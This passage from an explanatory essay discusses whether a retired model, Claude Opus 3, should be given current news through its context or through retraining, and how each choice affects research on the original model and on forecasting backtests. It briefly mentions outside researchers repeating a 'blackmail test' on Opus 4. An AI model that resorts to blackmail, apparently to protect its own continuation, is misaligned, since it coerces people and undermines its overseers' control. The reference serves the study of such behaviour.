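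A reader judging such an essay needs to know what the model had in its context. Opus 3's weights contain nothing about events after its release, so any accurate detail about a surprising event in 2026 must come from text someone supplied. An opinion on the event might reflect the slant of that text, as the earlier experiments on reading and political opinions suggest. The essays show what the model writes in response to particular prompts, but they are much weaker evidence of lasting preferences. Anthropic warns that context can bias a model's answers in retirement interviews.

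The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* criticizes the newsletter for another reason. It argues that a company that publicly discusses a model's preferences and gives the model a newsletter encourages vulnerable people to believe that chatbots are conscious. The article calls this gambling with people's mental health for publicity. It attributes the objection to unnamed critics, though part of the argument appears to be its own. Anthropic says it is uncertain about the moral status of its models and is acting partly as a precaution.

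Although the objection isn't about news, a weekly column on current events could make the problem worse because it looks like the work of someone who follows them. Listing the supplied articles above each essay would show where the information came from.

Giving Opus 3 the news would let it write about subjects readers care about now, and researchers could see how a 2024 model responds to events in 2026. But some researchers need the model as it was. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) lists limits on research into past models among the downsides of retiring them, especially research comparing them with newer ones. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, but outsiders can use only the models it keeps in service.

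Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 as retired on 15 June 2026, a little over a year after their release, and says that requests to retired models fail. Outside researchers can therefore no longer use Anthropic's own platforms to repeat the blackmail test on Opus 4 or the news questions on Sonnet 4. Training recent news into Opus 3 would cause a similar loss that is harder to notice, because the name would still be listed but the 2024 model would be gone.

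### One session or all of them

Text in the context affects one conversation, while training changes the weights that every conversation uses. If Anthropic gives Opus 3 a news article for an essay, researchers can still use the 2024 model in other conversations. If Anthropic instead trains the model on the article, researchers can use the 2024 version only if someone has kept the old weights and makes them available.

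For example, Anthropic might give Opus 3 an article about Norland's June election on Monday, and a researcher might ask it on Tuesday to predict that election from what it learned in training. Monday's article would not affect the prediction. If Anthropic had trained the model on the article, the researcher could no longer use the election as a test.

Separate sessions protect the original model only if nothing carries over between them. Anthropic's plan includes putting earlier essays into the context, so an essay about the election could reveal the result in the next week's session, as could stored memory. A researcher should therefore start with an empty context and record everything added to it.

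Anthropic could also train a copy of Opus 3 on the news and offer both versions under different names. That would preserve the original too, but the company says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. Putting an article in the model's context is much cheaper.

### Is the question about the present?

The decision to fill the gap depends on whether the person wants an answer about the present. The table shows the results of this test for several cases.

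| What someone asks | About the present? | What the model should have |
|---|---|---|
| A voter asks for this year's registration deadline | Yes | The current official page |
| An analyst asks who will win next month's election | Yes | The latest news and polls |
| A researcher tests whether a model could have predicted a past election | No | No information from after the test date |
| An experimenter tests how a model judges unfamiliar claims | No | No knowledge of the events |
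| A historian asks how a 1913 model responds to the Civil Rights Act | No | A description of the act, in that session only |
| A researcher compares Opus 3 with a newer model | No | The original weights and an empty context |
| A subscriber asks Opus 3 who governs Germany | Yes | Current information in the context, or a warning that its knowledge is old |

Opus 3 appears twice because the test applies to the question, not the model. The researcher chose a model with old knowledge and can allow for its age, but the subscriber may not realize the answer is out of date and can be misled, like a voter who gets an old deadline from any other assistant.

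Whether to fill the gap also depends on the kind of forecast. A forecast of next month's election should use everything known today, while a backtest has to exclude what people learned after the chosen date.

When a question is about the past, the gap is worth keeping only if later knowledge would spoil the answer, as it would if a student asked what ministers could have foreseen when Norland closed the Vell crossing. If the student asked why Norland closed it, documents that the government released later would help.

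People may also use an uninformed model for something it wasn't built for. Someone who wants current medical advice could use Talkie's public chat interface to ask how to treat a child's fever, and the answer would be based on books from before 1931. The page should show the cutoff date next to the text box.
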